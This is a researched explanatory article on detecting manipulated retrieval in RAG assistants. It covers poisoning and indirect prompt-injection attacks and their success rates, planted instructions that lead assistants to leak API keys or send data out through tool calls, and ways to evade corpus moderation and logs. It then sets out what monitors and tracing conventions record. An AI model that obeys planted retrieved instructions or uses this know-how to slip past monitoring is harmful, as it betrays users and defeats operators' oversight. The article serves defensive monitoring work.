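# Monitoring gaps in retrieval-augmented generation pipelines

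## How does retrieval-augmented generation work, and how can retrieval be manipulated?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) lets a large language model answer from documents as well as from what it learned in training. A model's training ends on some date and does not cover a company's private files, so a RAG system searches a collection of documents, the corpus, each time a user asks something and gives the model the best matches along with the question. Search engines that write summaries use RAG, as do many customer-support assistants and office chatbots. Much of its appeal is that the operator can update the corpus at any time without retraining the model.

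It also means that anyone who can change the corpus or the search results can change the answers. Manipulated retrieval is doing this deliberately. A monitor is any software or person that reads the system's records to detect such manipulation, and understanding its job requires knowing how the pipeline normally runs.

### From document to answer

An online shop's support assistant might answer questions using the shop's help pages, including its returns policy. In the first step, parsing, software downloads the returns page and strips out menus and formatting to leave plain text. Chunking splits that text into short pieces, often of around a hundred words, because a whole document covers too many topics to match one question well. One chunk contains the rule that customers may return faulty goods within 30 days. An embedding model turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that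 represents the text, so that similar texts have similar lists. The index stores each chunk with its embedding. These steps, together called ingestion, happen before anyone asks a question, often on a fixed schedule.

Later a customer asks how long she has to return a broken kettle. The retriever, the search component, converts her question into an embedding as well and compares it with the chunks in the index. Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, give the standard score, which in slightly simplified notation is:

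s(q, d) = sim(f(q), g(d))

Here q is the query and d is a chunk. The encoders f and g turn them into embeddings (some systems use the same encoder for both), and sim measures how similar the embeddings are. Often sim is the dot product, which multiplies the two embeddings number by number and adds up the results. Cosine similarity does the same after scaling both embeddings to length 1. The retriever sorts the chunks by score and keeps the k highest, which is called top-k selection.

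Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the customer's question has the embedding (0.6, 0.8) and k is 2.

| Chunk | Embedding | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Returns policy | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96 |
| Warranty terms | (0, 1) | 0.80 |
| Delivery times | (1, 0) | 0.60 |
| Descaling guide | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.28 |

The retriever selects the returns policy and the warranty terms. Suppose someone then adds a chunk with the embedding (0.28, 0.96). It scores 0.94, so it ranks second and displaces the warranty terms. This did not require changing the genuine returns policy or outranking it. The score measures only similarity to the question, not whether the text is true or who wrote it.

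Finally, software combines the retrieved chunks, now called passages, with the operator's instructions and the customer's question. The combined text, called the context, is everything the model receives to write its reply. Working systems add more stages. Trail of Bits' *Auditing the Ask Astro LLM Q&A app*, a security firm's review of an open-source support chatbot, describes a pipeline in which a model first rewords the question in two ways. A separate service then reorders the search results, and a model discards those it classifies as irrelevant. The remaining passages reach the final model as continuous plain text, with no reliable way to tell where one document ends and the next begins.

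### The two conditions for a successful attack

A poisoned passage is one that an attacker has planted or altered to produce a false answer or an unwanted action. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) sets out two conditions for such a passage. The retrieval condition is that the passage ranks among the top k retrieved for the attacker's target question. The generation condition is that it leads the model to the answer the attacker wants. The paper treats this second condition as met if the model would give that answer with the passage as its only context.

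Their comparisons show that meeting one condition is rarely enough. On Natural Questions, a standard set of search questions with a Wikipedia corpus, texts that closely resembled the question but supported no answer were retrieved every time and succeeded on 3% of questions. Texts optimised only to steer the model were never retrieved and succeeded on 2%. Retrieval is often the easier condition to meet. In *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains*, Xian, Wang and colleagues (2025) found medical question-answering retrievers vulnerable to poisoning across 225 combinations of corpus, retriever, query and targeted information.

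For the main experiment, Zou and colleagues chose 100 factual questions from each of three datasets and used GPT-4 to generate a wrong answer to each. They planted five texts per question in corpora of 2.7 to 8.8 million legitimate ones, and the retriever passed the top five results to the model. In the harder version of the attack, the attacker could not read the corpus or query the retriever or the model. With Google's PaLM 2, the attack success rate, meaning the share of targeted questions that drew the intended wrong answer, was still 97%, 99% and 91% on the three datasets. Across all eight models, the rate ranged from 88% to 99%.

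That result comes from 2023-generation models (PaLM 2, GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 and several versions of LLaMA-2 and Vicuna), although Zou and colleagues presented the paper at the USENIX Security Symposium only in August 2025. The test also favored the attacker by allowing five planted texts for five places. On Natural Questions, the planted texts took 96% of the places, so the model seldom had a genuine passage to weigh against them. Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, objects that such a test shows whether a model goes along with a context the attacker controls, but reveals little about how it handles conflicting evidence.

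The original attack has had lower but still substantial success rates in later work on newer models. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) reran it on ten models, including GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4, and measured success rates of 54% to 76% on Natural Questions. With GPT-4o-mini, the rate fell from 62% to 3% after they added a large number of texts containing the correct answer to the corpus. Those texts mostly pushed the planted ones out of the top five results. The attack's success therefore depends heavily on how much accurate material the corpus holds on the same point, and a company wiki may have only one page on a given rule.

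When Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026) limited the attacker to a single short text in *DenialRAG*, the PoisonedRAG method succeeded on 30% to 66% of questions with GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-flash. The strongest of the other published attacks succeeded on 91% to 99% with GPT-5.2 and 69% to 91% with GPT-5.5, depending on the dataset, though no method was the most successful in every case. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) tested a different attack, which uses two documents and succeeded 46.7% of the time on GPT-5.3, 60% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 93.3% on Llama 4.

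Some of these percentages are probably too high, because Zhurekbay and colleagues count a success whenever the wrong answer appears anywhere in the reply, even if the reply mentions it only to reject it. Dahal and Xiong (2026) tested the effect of this in *Prevented is Not Protected*, using one planted passage and an older, smaller model, Llama-3-8B. String matching flagged 60 replies out of 100, while a second model acting as judge found that only 35 endorsed the false claim and was unsure about another nine.

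Korn's experiment avoids both problems, since it uses one planted text among ten retrieved and counts only replies that convey the wrong answer and fail to give the right one. It also separates the two conditions. A plain false passage, written with no attempt to suit the retriever, reached the top ten for about 61.5% of questions and fooled GPT-5-mini in 52.1% of those cases. Multiplying the two gives 32%, close to the 32.8% Korn measured overall. For the crafted passage, Korn used CorruptRAG, an attack from *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) that needs only one text per question. It reached the top ten almost every time and succeeded on 83.0% of questions. Three more elaborate pipeline designs, such as one in which the model runs its own follow-up searches, lowered that success rate to between 27.0% and 51.9% but did not eliminate the problem.

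### Four aims and the evidence they leave

Success rates combine attacks that leave quite different traces for a monitor to find. Those traces depend largely on what the attacker wants from the answer.

The simplest aim is to make the assistant state a false fact. For example, a planted page wrongly gives the returns window as 14 days, and the assistant repeats this to a customer. Because the passage is relevant and the answer agrees with it, the record of the request looks like that of a correct answer. Any sign of the error would be in another passage that disagrees or in an earlier version of the same page. Honest mistakes leave the same evidence, and Korn uses the plain false passage as a stand-in for outdated or incorrect company documents. Small edits to genuine text are even harder to detect. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation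 Knowledge* (2026) reports a finding by Giri and colleagues that an automated checker reliably blocked planted instructions but had trouble with in-place changes such as a swapped name.

The second kind of attack is indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker places instructions in content that the system will retrieve, and the model may follow them as if the user had given them. The passage itself is odd, such as a help page for customers that contains a sentence addressed to a machine. The system may then do something the user didn't request, such as opening a link or sending a message, which leaves its own record. Zou and colleagues consider such attacks less stealthy for this reason and point to earlier detectors that caught most of them with few false alarms. Without monitoring, however, the attacks are effective. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, planted instructions to give a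 particular wrong answer succeeded on 94% of Natural Questions items with GPT-4o-mini. An attacker can thus use an instruction to deliver a false fact, in which case a monitor can check the passage's wording as well as the claim.

An attacker may also want the assistant to give no answer at all. Zhang and colleagues tested three attacks that make the system give replies such as "I don't know", with success rates between 59% and 87% on the same questions. The evidence of such an attack is a refusal on a question that the corpus can answer, which a monitor can recognise only if it can check what the corpus contains. Refusals also have many innocent causes. One of Korn's designs, in which several copies of the model debate the passages, failed to answer 41.4% of questions with no attack under way. Researchers usually count a refusal as a failed attack, as the *LightRAG* paper observes, so a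 defence can bring the measured attack success rate close to zero by refusing most queries. A monitor built around that measure would miss attacks meant to cause refusals. In a narrower variant, the system refuses only questions that contain a chosen phrase, such as a company's name, so the overall refusal rate may barely change.

The fourth aim is a biased recommendation. Zou and colleagues give the example of an assistant that favours one brand when a user asks for advice on consumer products. Each answer may be defensible and contain only true statements, so the bias shows only when the brand's frequency across many answers is compared with records from an earlier period. Their main experiment did not measure this aim because it used only questions with one checkable answer. *FlipedRAG* (Chen et al., 2025) and *Topic-FlipRAG* (Gong et al., 2025), among others, study closely related attacks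 that manipulate the opinion an answer expresses.

### Who can write to a corpus

Most of these attacks require only adding text to the corpus, which more people can do than an operator might expect. Outsiders can add text to any corpus that draws on the open web. Zou and colleagues mention fake news, purpose-built websites and Wikipedia edits as ways to do this, and cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia documents. If an assistant searches a mailbox, anyone who knows the address can add a document by sending an email.

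Trail of Bits audited Ask Astro, a chatbot that ingested public GitHub issues and Stack Overflow threads alongside official documentation. It skipped Stack Overflow answers with a score of zero or lower but otherwise treated community posts as being as authoritative as the documentation. The auditors pointed out that an attacker could post a discussion just before a scheduled ingestion and delete it right afterwards, so the text would stay in the index but the forum's moderators would have nothing to see. A flaw in the handling of GitHub issues, which the developers have since fixed, also let an outsider forge the names of the people in a thread.

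Partners write to the corpus when a company imports a supplier's catalogue or a licensed database, and an intruder in the partner's systems gains the same access. Employees write to it whenever they edit a shared page. Someone with a stolen account can do whatever its owner could, and the log will show the owner's name. Assistants with persistent memory also write to the corpus when they store their own text for later retrieval.

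### Why this is a monitoring problem

Munir and colleagues write that a RAG system treats every retrieved passage as trustworthy by default. Drawing on earlier research, Zhurekbay and colleagues add that when a retrieved text contradicts what a model learned in training, the model often follows the text, provided it is coherent and sounds authoritative. Operators usually want this. If a shop shortens its returns window to 14 days, its assistant has to use the new page rather than older information. Retrieval would serve no purpose if the model didn't trust the retrieved text at all.

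An attack can therefore succeed without any malfunction. The retriever still returns the most similar chunks, and the model still answers from them. The attacker may never touch the model, its instructions or the servers, so the usual signs of a break-in can be absent. Screening documents before indexing them helps only to a point. Trail of Bits argues that no algorithm can flawlessly decide whether a forum post is misleading, and that any sufficiently useful RAG system will index some malicious text.

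The 14-day answer reads the same whether the shop changed its policy or an attacker planted the page. The operator can tell the two cases apart only from records of who wrote the text, when it entered the corpus and what it replaced, and a monitor can use those facts only if the pipeline recorded them at the time.

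## What must a monitor record to detect manipulated retrieval?

An employee in a company's accounts department asks the office assistant for a supplier's bank details. The retriever fetches five passages: the supplier's entry in the supplier register, a contract, an old invoice, an email about deliveries and the payments policy. The register and the invoice both list an account ending in 4417. The payments policy, which someone edited that afternoon, contains a claim that the supplier has changed banks and now uses an account ending in 9032. The assistant gives the employee the account ending in 9032, and the company's payment goes to a thief.

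This example is fictional, but security researchers have demonstrated something similar. Zenity Labs' *Techniques from Zenity's GenAI Attacks Matrix Incorporated into MITRE ATLAS* describes an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, in which a user asked for a vendor's bank details and received the attacker's instead, with a reference to a legitimate-looking file. According to Fortune (2024), the researcher who demonstrated it did not have to break into any email account.

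### An exact definition of a blind spot

If the supplier really had changed banks, a finance clerk would have updated the policy page, the retriever would have fetched the same five passages, and the assistant would have answered 9032. A log of only questions and answers would therefore be identical for the fraud and the genuine change.

This can be stated exactly. Let h be a complete history of the pipeline, meaning everything that happened from the writing of the documents to the answer, and let R(h) be the records that history leaves. A manipulated history m is a blind spot if there is some honest history h for which

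R(m) = R(h)

The monitor has only the records to go on, so any rule it applies must give the same verdict in both cases. Better software doesn't help, and neither does a more careful analyst. An alarm that goes off for the fraud will also go off for the genuine bank change. The records don't even shift the odds between the two. If both histories are certain to produce the records r, Bayes' rule gives

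P(m | r) / P(h | r) = P(m) / P(h)

If genuine bank changes are fifty times as common as this fraud, the odds that a change is genuine are still fifty to one after someone reads the log.

The definition has a precedent in control theory. *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo, 2012) analyses attacks on systems such as power grids and water networks. It defines an attack as undetectable if some normal operating condition would have produced the same measurements. That condition need not be the one that held before the attack. A monitor therefore can't detect manipulation just by checking whether an account number has changed, because account numbers sometimes change legitimately.

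Pasqualetti and colleagues also proved that a monitor which judges each moment separately cannot detect any attack that alters only the system's internal state. A monitor that compares measurements over time can detect some of these attacks, possibly with fewer measurements. Their proofs assume linear equations, which don't describe a language model, so only the definition strictly applies here. Still, a RAG pipeline has a similar weakness, because a snapshot of the policy page doesn't show whether the page read differently yesterday.

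A monitor can remove a blind spot only by recording a fact that differs between the manipulated history and the honest one. For each manipulation, an operator can look for the honest history that most resembles it and find where the two diverge. In the supplier case, they diverge well before retrieval, when somebody edits the policy page.

The monitor must also record facts that the attacker cannot forge. In an experiment in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a simple check on where information came from trusted a statement of origin inside the text. A single planted line therefore defeated the check in most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. The remedy was to have the surrounding software link each result to the request that produced it.

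Some different histories produce identical records, however much the operator logs. If a clerk enters a wrong account number, the log contains the same edit, name and time whether the clerk did it by mistake or on purpose, because no field records intention. When records do differ, the monitor still has to detect the difference and interpret it correctly.

### What to record at each stage

The table applies this reasoning to the pipeline. Each row gives a record and a manipulation that could pass for normal operation without it.

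| Stage | What to record | Manipulation it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Ingestion | Source and author, taken from the source system and not from the text | An outsider's page that claims to be official |
| Ingestion | Time of ingestion and a hash of the parsed text | An edit to a genuine page; text posted just before ingestion and deleted afterwards |
| Index | Every write and deletion, with the account responsible | A chunk added without going through ingestion; removal of a page that contradicts a false one |
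| Index | Version of the embedding model | A substituted model that changes which chunks rank highly |
| Retrieval | The user's question and every rewritten query | A rewording that steers the search towards a planted passage |
| Retrieval | The user's permissions | A passage anyone could have written, placed next to private files |
| Retrieval | All candidates, with scores and ranks before and after reranking | A genuine passage pushed out of the results; a planted one promoted |
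| Context assembly | Exact text and order of everything sent to the model | Hidden instructions; a passage altered after retrieval |
| Generation | The answer and its citations, with the chunk each citation refers to | A false claim credited to a genuine document |
| Generation | Tool calls, with their inputs and results | Data sent elsewhere while the answer looks normal |

A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a text. With a modern hash function, changing even one character changes the fingerprint, and nobody can reconstruct a long text from it. The ingestion code that Trail of Bits printed in its audit of Ask Astro has a field that appears to be meant for a hash, but the program fills it with an empty string for GitHub issues. The same code writes the author's name into the body of the document, which is why an outsider could forge it. A separate author field, filled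 from the platform's account data, would have kept the name apart from the document's text.

The hash needs to cover the parsed text because parsing can change what a document says. Ask Astro removed boilerplate from GitHub discussions by deleting everything between an opening phrase and the last appearance of a closing phrase. A commenter could erase the earlier discussion from the indexed copy by repeating the closing phrase, while people reading the thread on GitHub still saw all of it. The developers have since fixed this. A monitor that had recorded only a hash of the original page would have had no evidence that text was missing.

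The most useful check on the index is to compare it with the ingestion log, since a chunk with no matching entry was added some other way. Deletions matter as much as additions, because removing the supplier's register entry leaves fewer passages that contradict the false policy. Trail of Bits recommends that operators also record what human moderators do to the data. Recording the embedding model's version also helps prevent false alarms. Upgrading the model can shift rankings across the whole corpus, and a monitor with no record of the upgrade may flag the shift as an attack.

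A monitor must record more than the passages that reached the model. *Manifest-Assisted Retrieval in Artificial Intelligence Search* (2026) points out that an attacker can manipulate rankings during the search or the reranking, before the software builds the final context. If a passage ranked second in the search and eleventh after reranking, an investigator would look first at the reranker. With only the final five passages on record, she wouldn't know that it had been a candidate. The monitor should also record rewritten queries, because an attacker can manipulate those too. Trail of Bits found that a crafted question could make Ask Astro's rewording model produce arbitrary text, which the system would then use as a search query.

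A case in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, shows why a monitor should record permissions as well as retrieved text. A researcher with an ordinary account in a Slack workspace posted a message in a public channel, and Slack's assistant indexed it. When another user later asked the assistant for an API key, a kind of password for software, it retrieved both the planted message and the real key from that user's private channels. It then followed the planted instructions and put the key in a link that would send it to the attacker. A log of the retrieved text would show two messages that matched the question. With author and permission records, a reviewer could also see that one came from a channel where any member could post and the other from a private channel.

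For context assembly, Cui and Liu (2026), in *Needle-in-RAG*, log the ranked results with their identifiers, the subset that went into the prompt, the complete prompt and the answer. They also log each chunk's position in the prompt, so that an investigator can trace any phrase back to its source. This logging needs no extra model calls. If the pipeline summarises or merges text, the operator needs to keep both the original and the result. In tests that Shah and Kathrotia cite, 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model kept a claim but dropped the limits on how far to trust its source when they merged an assistant's stored memories.

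An assistant's answer can look harmless even when an attack has worked. Microsoft (2026) describes a scenario in which a financial analyst asks an assistant a routine question about a supplier and gets a reply that looks normal, while the assistant gathers sensitive financial records and sends them to an outside server as part of a tool call. Microsoft notes that each action is within the assistant's normal range and that default settings may raise no alert. The hidden instructions are in the tool's description, not in a retrieved document, so the monitor's record of the context should include tool descriptions. The monitor should also record the inputs to the tool call, which are the clearest evidence of the theft.

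### What an investigator can conclude

Weeks after the payment, the supplier complains that its invoice is unpaid. The records the company kept determine how much an investigator can establish.

If she has only the answer, she knows that the assistant gave an account number ending in 9032. A phone call to the supplier confirms that the number is wrong, but the model may have invented it or copied an honest mistake or a planted falsehood. A citation in the answer doesn't show which of these happened, because an attacker can manipulate citations too. Zenity Labs lists several ways to do this, including citing the wrong source, inventing a source, and citing a real source for data it doesn't contain.

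Suppose the answer cites "[3]". That label means something only if the system saved which passage was number 3. Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, tested how much this link matters, using 64 saved actions by AI agents in a simulated bank. In one of them, an agent read a bill, sent money to the account number on it and cited an input labelled "in-3". The researchers wanted to know which earlier record both contained the account number and was the one the agent had cited. In slightly simplified notation, the answer is

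J = H ∩ m(B)

where H is the set of earlier records containing the number, B is the set of labels the agent cited, and m is the table that translates labels into records. The symbol ∩ means that only records in both sets count.

The researchers gave the logs to two language models acting as investigators. In 28 of the 64 cases, the question had no supportable answer without the table, and the correct response was to say so. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made an unsupported claim in 26 of the 28. The complete records confirmed 22 of those claims, but the evidence Sonnet had been given did not establish them. GPT-5.6 Luna made 21 unsupported claims, of which 12 were right. With the table, Sonnet gave a correct and supported answer in 24 cases and Luna in 21. A simple matching program with no language model handled all 64 cases correctly with or without the table.

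Scoring only accuracy would have counted most of Sonnet's guesses as good investigative work. The study is small, and Yun and colleagues removed the tables on purpose, so it doesn't show how often real logs lack them. They also didn't test human investigators. One lesson is that logs should distinguish an empty field from a missing one. An empty citation list shows that the model cited nothing, but an investigator can't tell whether it did if the list is missing.

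With document identifiers, the investigator can narrow her search to five documents out of perhaps a million. If the thief restored the policy page on the evening of the fraud, no document now contains 9032, and she may well conclude, wrongly, that the model made the number up. She would then go to the model's supplier instead of to whoever edited the page. If the false text is still there, she has a suspect passage but can't be sure it was there when the employee asked.

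The exact text of the context removes that doubt, because it shows 9032 only in the policy passage and 4417 in two others. It also lets her rerun the request. Cui and Liu's method masks one passage at a time, reruns the model and checks whether the bad answer goes away, then repeats this with sentences and shorter phrases inside the passage responsible. If masking the policy passage changes the answer to 4417, she has good evidence that the answer depended on that passage, as long as she can still query the same version of the model. She can't tell from the text why the policy said 9032, because the context would be exactly the same if the supplier had changed banks and the company's register was out of date.

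The edit history distinguishes between most of the remaining possibilities. It shows that the page listed account 4417 until 16:52, when a purchasing employee's account changed it to 9032, that the employee in accounts asked her question at 17:10, and that the same purchasing account changed the page back at 19:30. An honest update would normally have stayed in place. An honest mistake that someone caught and corrected could produce the same edits, so the investigator still needs the supplier to confirm that it never changed banks and, if possible, the name of the person who holds account 9032. The investigator also can't tell whether the purchasing employee made the edits or someone else used the account.

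With the combined records, she can also search all requests for the hash of the false version and list everyone who received it during those two and a half hours, including people who haven't yet made a payment.

### What recording costs

The log needed to solve this case contains a supplier's bank details, part of a contract, an email and the name of everyone who asked about them. OpenTelemetry is a widely used open standard for recording what software does. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* treats a model's instructions, inputs and outputs as sensitive and often large, and advises tools not to record them unless the operator chooses to. It cites storage costs, regulation and the need for different access rules for operational and user data. The security firm Intrinsec's *LLM Threat Atlas* (2026) lists leaks through logs, transcripts and poor control over how long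 companies keep them among the main risks of company AI systems.

Privacy risk is the hardest of these drawbacks to reduce, because the personal details in a log are often the evidence. If the company masks account numbers before storing the context, the investigator can no longer see that one passage gave a different number from the others. Privacy law may also require a company to delete personal data that an investigator later needs. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026), which proposes a standard framework for such records, leaves privacy protection for sensitive logs to future research.

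A simple assistant's contexts take up relatively little storage. If each holds about 2,000 words, or roughly 12 kilobytes, then 100,000 requests a day produce 1.2 gigabytes a day, or about 440 gigabytes a year. An assistant that reads 100,000 words per request would need fifty times as much, around 22 terabytes a year. Companies often delete logs after a few weeks to save money, but they have to keep them for longer than the fraud takes to surface, and a supplier may not complain about an unpaid invoice for a month or two.

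Access to the log is itself a security problem, because the log gathers passages from documents that have separate permissions. A technician who can read the whole log can read passages from contracts that the assistant would have refused to show him. The log therefore needs controls at least as strict as those on the most sensitive document in it, and a record of who reads it. Shah and Kathrotia point out that a language model checking the log for attacks also processes the attacker's text and may follow instructions planted there.

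Write access to the log matters even more. MITRE ATLAS describes an attack on desktop chat applications in which an attacker with a user's stolen login token could overwrite or delete chat history to hide what they had done. In Shah and Kathrotia's design, the software around the model writes the log to a store that the assistant can't modify. Each entry contains the hash of the one before it, so later changes break the chain. In 240 test runs with planted faults, the design caught violations that ordinary logs missed, and its simple checks took microseconds. The chain doesn't protect against an operator who can rewrite the whole store, and Shah and Kathrotia acknowledge two other open problems: attackers who flood the log with events, and actions outside the channels it covers.

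### Full text, hashes or a sample

Of the three approaches, keeping the full text of every request preserves the most evidence. It alone reliably lets an investigator read and rerun any past request, but a leak of these records would also do the most damage. The ingestion and index records are still needed, because the context contains the false policy but doesn't identify who wrote it.

Hashes take up very little space and expose much less than the full text. With them, the investigator can establish that the policy passage changed between Monday and Tuesday and find every request that used the changed version. She can't read what it said or tell whether the change was a corrected comma or a new account number, because either produces a different hash. If an old copy of the page turns up in a backup, comparing its hash with the recorded one can confirm that it is the version the model received.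 Hashes offer weaker privacy for short values, because a computer can quickly try all 100 million eight-digit account numbers and look for a match. For identifiers, Shah and Kathrotia recommend keyed hashes, which nobody can test this way without the secret key.

Sampling keeps complete records of some requests and nothing of the rest. If the company keeps each trace with probability p and the attack affects n requests, the chance that it keeps none of them is

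(1 − p)^n

A log that samples 1% of requests has a 99% chance of missing a single fraudulent answer. If an attack affects ten requests, the chance of missing them all is still about 90%. The attack would have to affect 299 requests before the company had a 95% chance of logging at least one. Sampling works reasonably well for detecting manipulation spread over many answers, such as a steady bias towards one brand, but poorly for detecting an attack on a single question that a few people ask.

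Companies can combine these methods by logging identifiers and hashes for every request and keeping one copy of each version of each chunk in a separate store with stricter access. Five 32-byte hashes take up 160 bytes, compared with about 3,000 for five 100-word passages. To rebuild the whole context, the company also has to keep the question, the instructions and the order of the passages, and it has to retain old chunk versions for as long as any request refers to them. For live systems where volume or privacy is a concern, OpenTelemetry similarly recommends storing the content externally and putting references to it in the trace. If a tool supports such uploads, the standard advises running them for every request, including those that sampling drops from the trace.

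## What do current tracing tools and audit logs record?

Many companies that run a RAG assistant already keep some records of its activity. Developers use tracing tools to find slow or broken steps, and compliance staff use audit logs to check who opened which file. A trace records one request and consists of spans, each covering one step. In the supplier case, the trace of the accounts employee's question might have one span for the search and another for the model's reply. Security staff can also search these records for manipulation, but what they find depends on fields that other people chose for different purposes.

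### OpenTelemetry's retrieval span

Tracing tools from different companies can produce comparable records if they follow a shared convention that names each field and sets its requirement level. OpenTelemetry added a retrieval span to its generative AI conventions in version 1.40, according to the database company Greptime (2026). OpenTelemetry's April 2026 text gives this span "Development" status, so its fields may still change.

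Only the operation name is always mandatory. A few other fields are mandatory when they apply, such as the data source identifier, or the error type if the search failed. The query text and retrieved documents are opt-in, so a tool leaves them out unless the operator turns them on.

If the company in the supplier case had installed a tool that follows this convention and kept the default settings, the span for the employee's search would show that a retrieval took place, which data source it searched and how long it took. It would not show that the thief had tampered with the payments policy.

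Turning on the documents field helps somewhat, since each document should then have at least an identifier and a relevance score. The trace would list the payments policy among the five results, but the identifier leads only to the current page, which the thief has restored. The convention doesn't require the passage's text or a hash of it, its source, its author, the document's version or the time of ingestion. The full list of fields in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* has no dedicated entry for a document's author, version, hash or ingestion time, so a developer who wants them has to add custom fields.

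The relevance score preserves a little information about the text. If the company also recorded the question and kept the same embedding model, an investigator can recompute the score from the current page and compare it with the recorded one. In the kettle example, the returns policy scored 0.96. If the trace had recorded 0.97 for that chunk, the investigator would have reason to think that the text had changed since. She couldn't recover the earlier wording, and a match would prove little, because different texts can have the same score and rounding hides small edits. The comparison also fails if the recorded score came from a reranker that the company can no longer run.

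The passages themselves may appear in the span for the model's reply, which has an opt-in field for the messages sent to the model. In a RAG pipeline, those messages normally include the passages. However, tools may let users filter or shorten the messages, and OpenTelemetry warns that the messages can exceed the size limits of the systems that store traces. A poisoned passage near the end of a long context could therefore influence the answer but be missing from the record. The trace should at least show whether the tool cut the text.

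When an AI agent searches through a tool, the tracing software may record a tool call instead of a retrieval. The convention has a tool type for such searches, "datastore", with separate opt-in fields for inputs and results. A monitor that reads only retrieval spans would miss these searches even if the operator had turned on every retrieval field.

Tracing also starts too late to capture many attacks. The trace in the supplier case begins at 17:10 with the employee's question, 18 minutes after the thief edited the policy. The convention's standard operations include chat, computing embeddings, tool calls and retrieval, but not adding, changing or deleting chunks in the index. A company that wants ingestion in its traces would have to define its own operations, which the convention allows. Otherwise it needs a separate ingestion log whose document identifiers match those in the traces.

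### A convention that is still changing

The April text no longer contains the current rules. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 so that they could develop on their own schedule. As of 21 August, the new repository had no official release and still marked the conventions as "Development". OpenTelemetry's *Moved* confirms that the project no longer maintains the old page. The conventions still cover retrieval, and an event that records the model's full inputs and outputs is still opt-in. Anyone building a monitor needs to check the field list for the exact version their software uses.

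Such changes can silently disable a monitor. According to Greptime, version 1.37 replaced the practice of recording one event per message, which had produced too many events in long conversations and made them hard to query. The project has also removed an earlier field for prompts without a direct replacement. A detection rule that searches that field for suspicious instructions would find nothing after an upgrade, and the security team would see the same empty report as in a week without attacks.

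A company can also update its tracing software and still get no retrieval spans in the standard format. Tools built on version 1.36 or earlier are supposed to keep producing the old fields until a developer chooses the new ones, and the retrieval span was added later. A sensible precaution after each upgrade is to send a harmless test document through the pipeline and check that the monitor's rules find it.

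### What other tracing tools make room for

OpenInference is the convention behind Phoenix, a tracing tool from Arize. Its guide, *RETRIEVER Spans* (2026), lists fields for the search query and for each document's identifier, text, score and metadata. The separate text field lets an investigator read what the retriever returned without extracting it from the prompt. But the only required field is the label that marks the span as a retriever span, so a tool could leave out every document and still comply.

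The metadata field can hold an author, a version number, a hash and an ingestion time if the developer puts them there. Because the field is free-form, one team may write "author" where another writes "last_edited_by", and a monitor built for the first team's traces won't work on the second's. The tracing tool also can't supply facts that the pipeline has discarded. If the ingestion code drops the author's name when it splits a page into chunks, the metadata will lack it. If the code takes the name from the document's text, as Ask Astro's did, any forged name will appear in the trace.

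An example span in Arize's documentation records the model's full input, which contains passages from postal rules, including the permitted dimensions of a card, followed by an instruction to answer from those documents. An investigator could use such a record to check whether a false statement reached the model. But the passages and the instruction are in one block of text, so the investigator would also need the retriever span to reliably tell which document a sentence came from.

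Traceloop, another tracing company, extends OpenTelemetry in a project called OpenLLMetry. Traceloop's *GenAI Semantic Conventions* describes the extra fields that OpenLLMetry adds to the relevant spans for prompts, the model's replies and the amount of text processed. A company that uses OpenLLMetry is therefore more likely to have a record of the model's input than one that relies on OpenTelemetry's defaults.

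A list of available fields is a poor guide to what a company actually records. Wang points out that the conventions standardise the meaning of records but don't make every part of a system produce them. The quickest way to check what is recorded is to ask the assistant a question whose source document is known and then inspect the stored trace. If the trace contains only a document identifier and a score, the operator knows before an incident that the document's text won't be available from the trace.

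### Why a poisoned answer can get good quality scores

Many developers also record quality scores for their assistant's answers. OpenTelemetry has fields to store the name of a measure, its score, a label such as "relevant" and a written explanation, but other software, often a second language model, has to read the answer and score it. Developers use the scores to find bad answers, and might hope that a poisoned answer would score badly too.

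Two common measures are relevance, which assesses whether the passages or the answer fit the question, and faithfulness, which assesses whether the passages support the answer. One way to calculate faithfulness is to split the answer into separate claims and count how many the passages support:

faithfulness = supported claims / all claims

Suppose the assistant replies that the supplier has changed banks and now uses an account ending in 9032. That answer makes two claims, and the false policy contains both, so the answer's faithfulness is 2/2, or 1. The passage is also highly relevant because it directly concerns the supplier's bank details. Neither measure depends on whether the passage is true.

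A model can even get a lower faithfulness score for resisting an attack. If the only retrieved passage wrongly gives the boiling point of water at sea level as 90 °C, a model that repeats the error scores 1, while one that correctly answers 100 °C from its training scores 0.

A successful poisoning attack tends to score well on both relevance and faithfulness, even when the attacker makes no attempt to deceive the evaluator. The poisoned passage normally meets both of Zou and colleagues' conditions, retrieval and generation. A passage that ranks highly in retrieval will often look relevant to an evaluator, and if the model then takes its answer from that passage, the evaluator will usually judge the answer faithful. Crude attacks are an exception, because a string of near-gibberish can match the question's embedding and still look irrelevant to a reader.

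Quality scores are more useful for detecting attacks that disrupt the answer. If a planted passage makes the assistant refuse a reasonable question, the answer's relevance score should fall. If a hidden instruction makes it discuss something unrelated, both scores may fall. Ordinary failures cause the same drops, so a low score is a reason to check the trace but doesn't establish an attack.

A different evaluator could check for disagreement between passages, such as the two conflicting account numbers in the supplier case. Disagreement is a better warning sign than faithfulness, although a legitimate update can also cause it.

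Developers can also compare answers with known correct ones. This tests whether answers are true, but only for questions someone has prepared in advance, and few companies would prepare one for each supplier's account number. A test that runs at midnight would have missed the false policy even with the right question, because the policy was in place only from 16:52 to 19:30.

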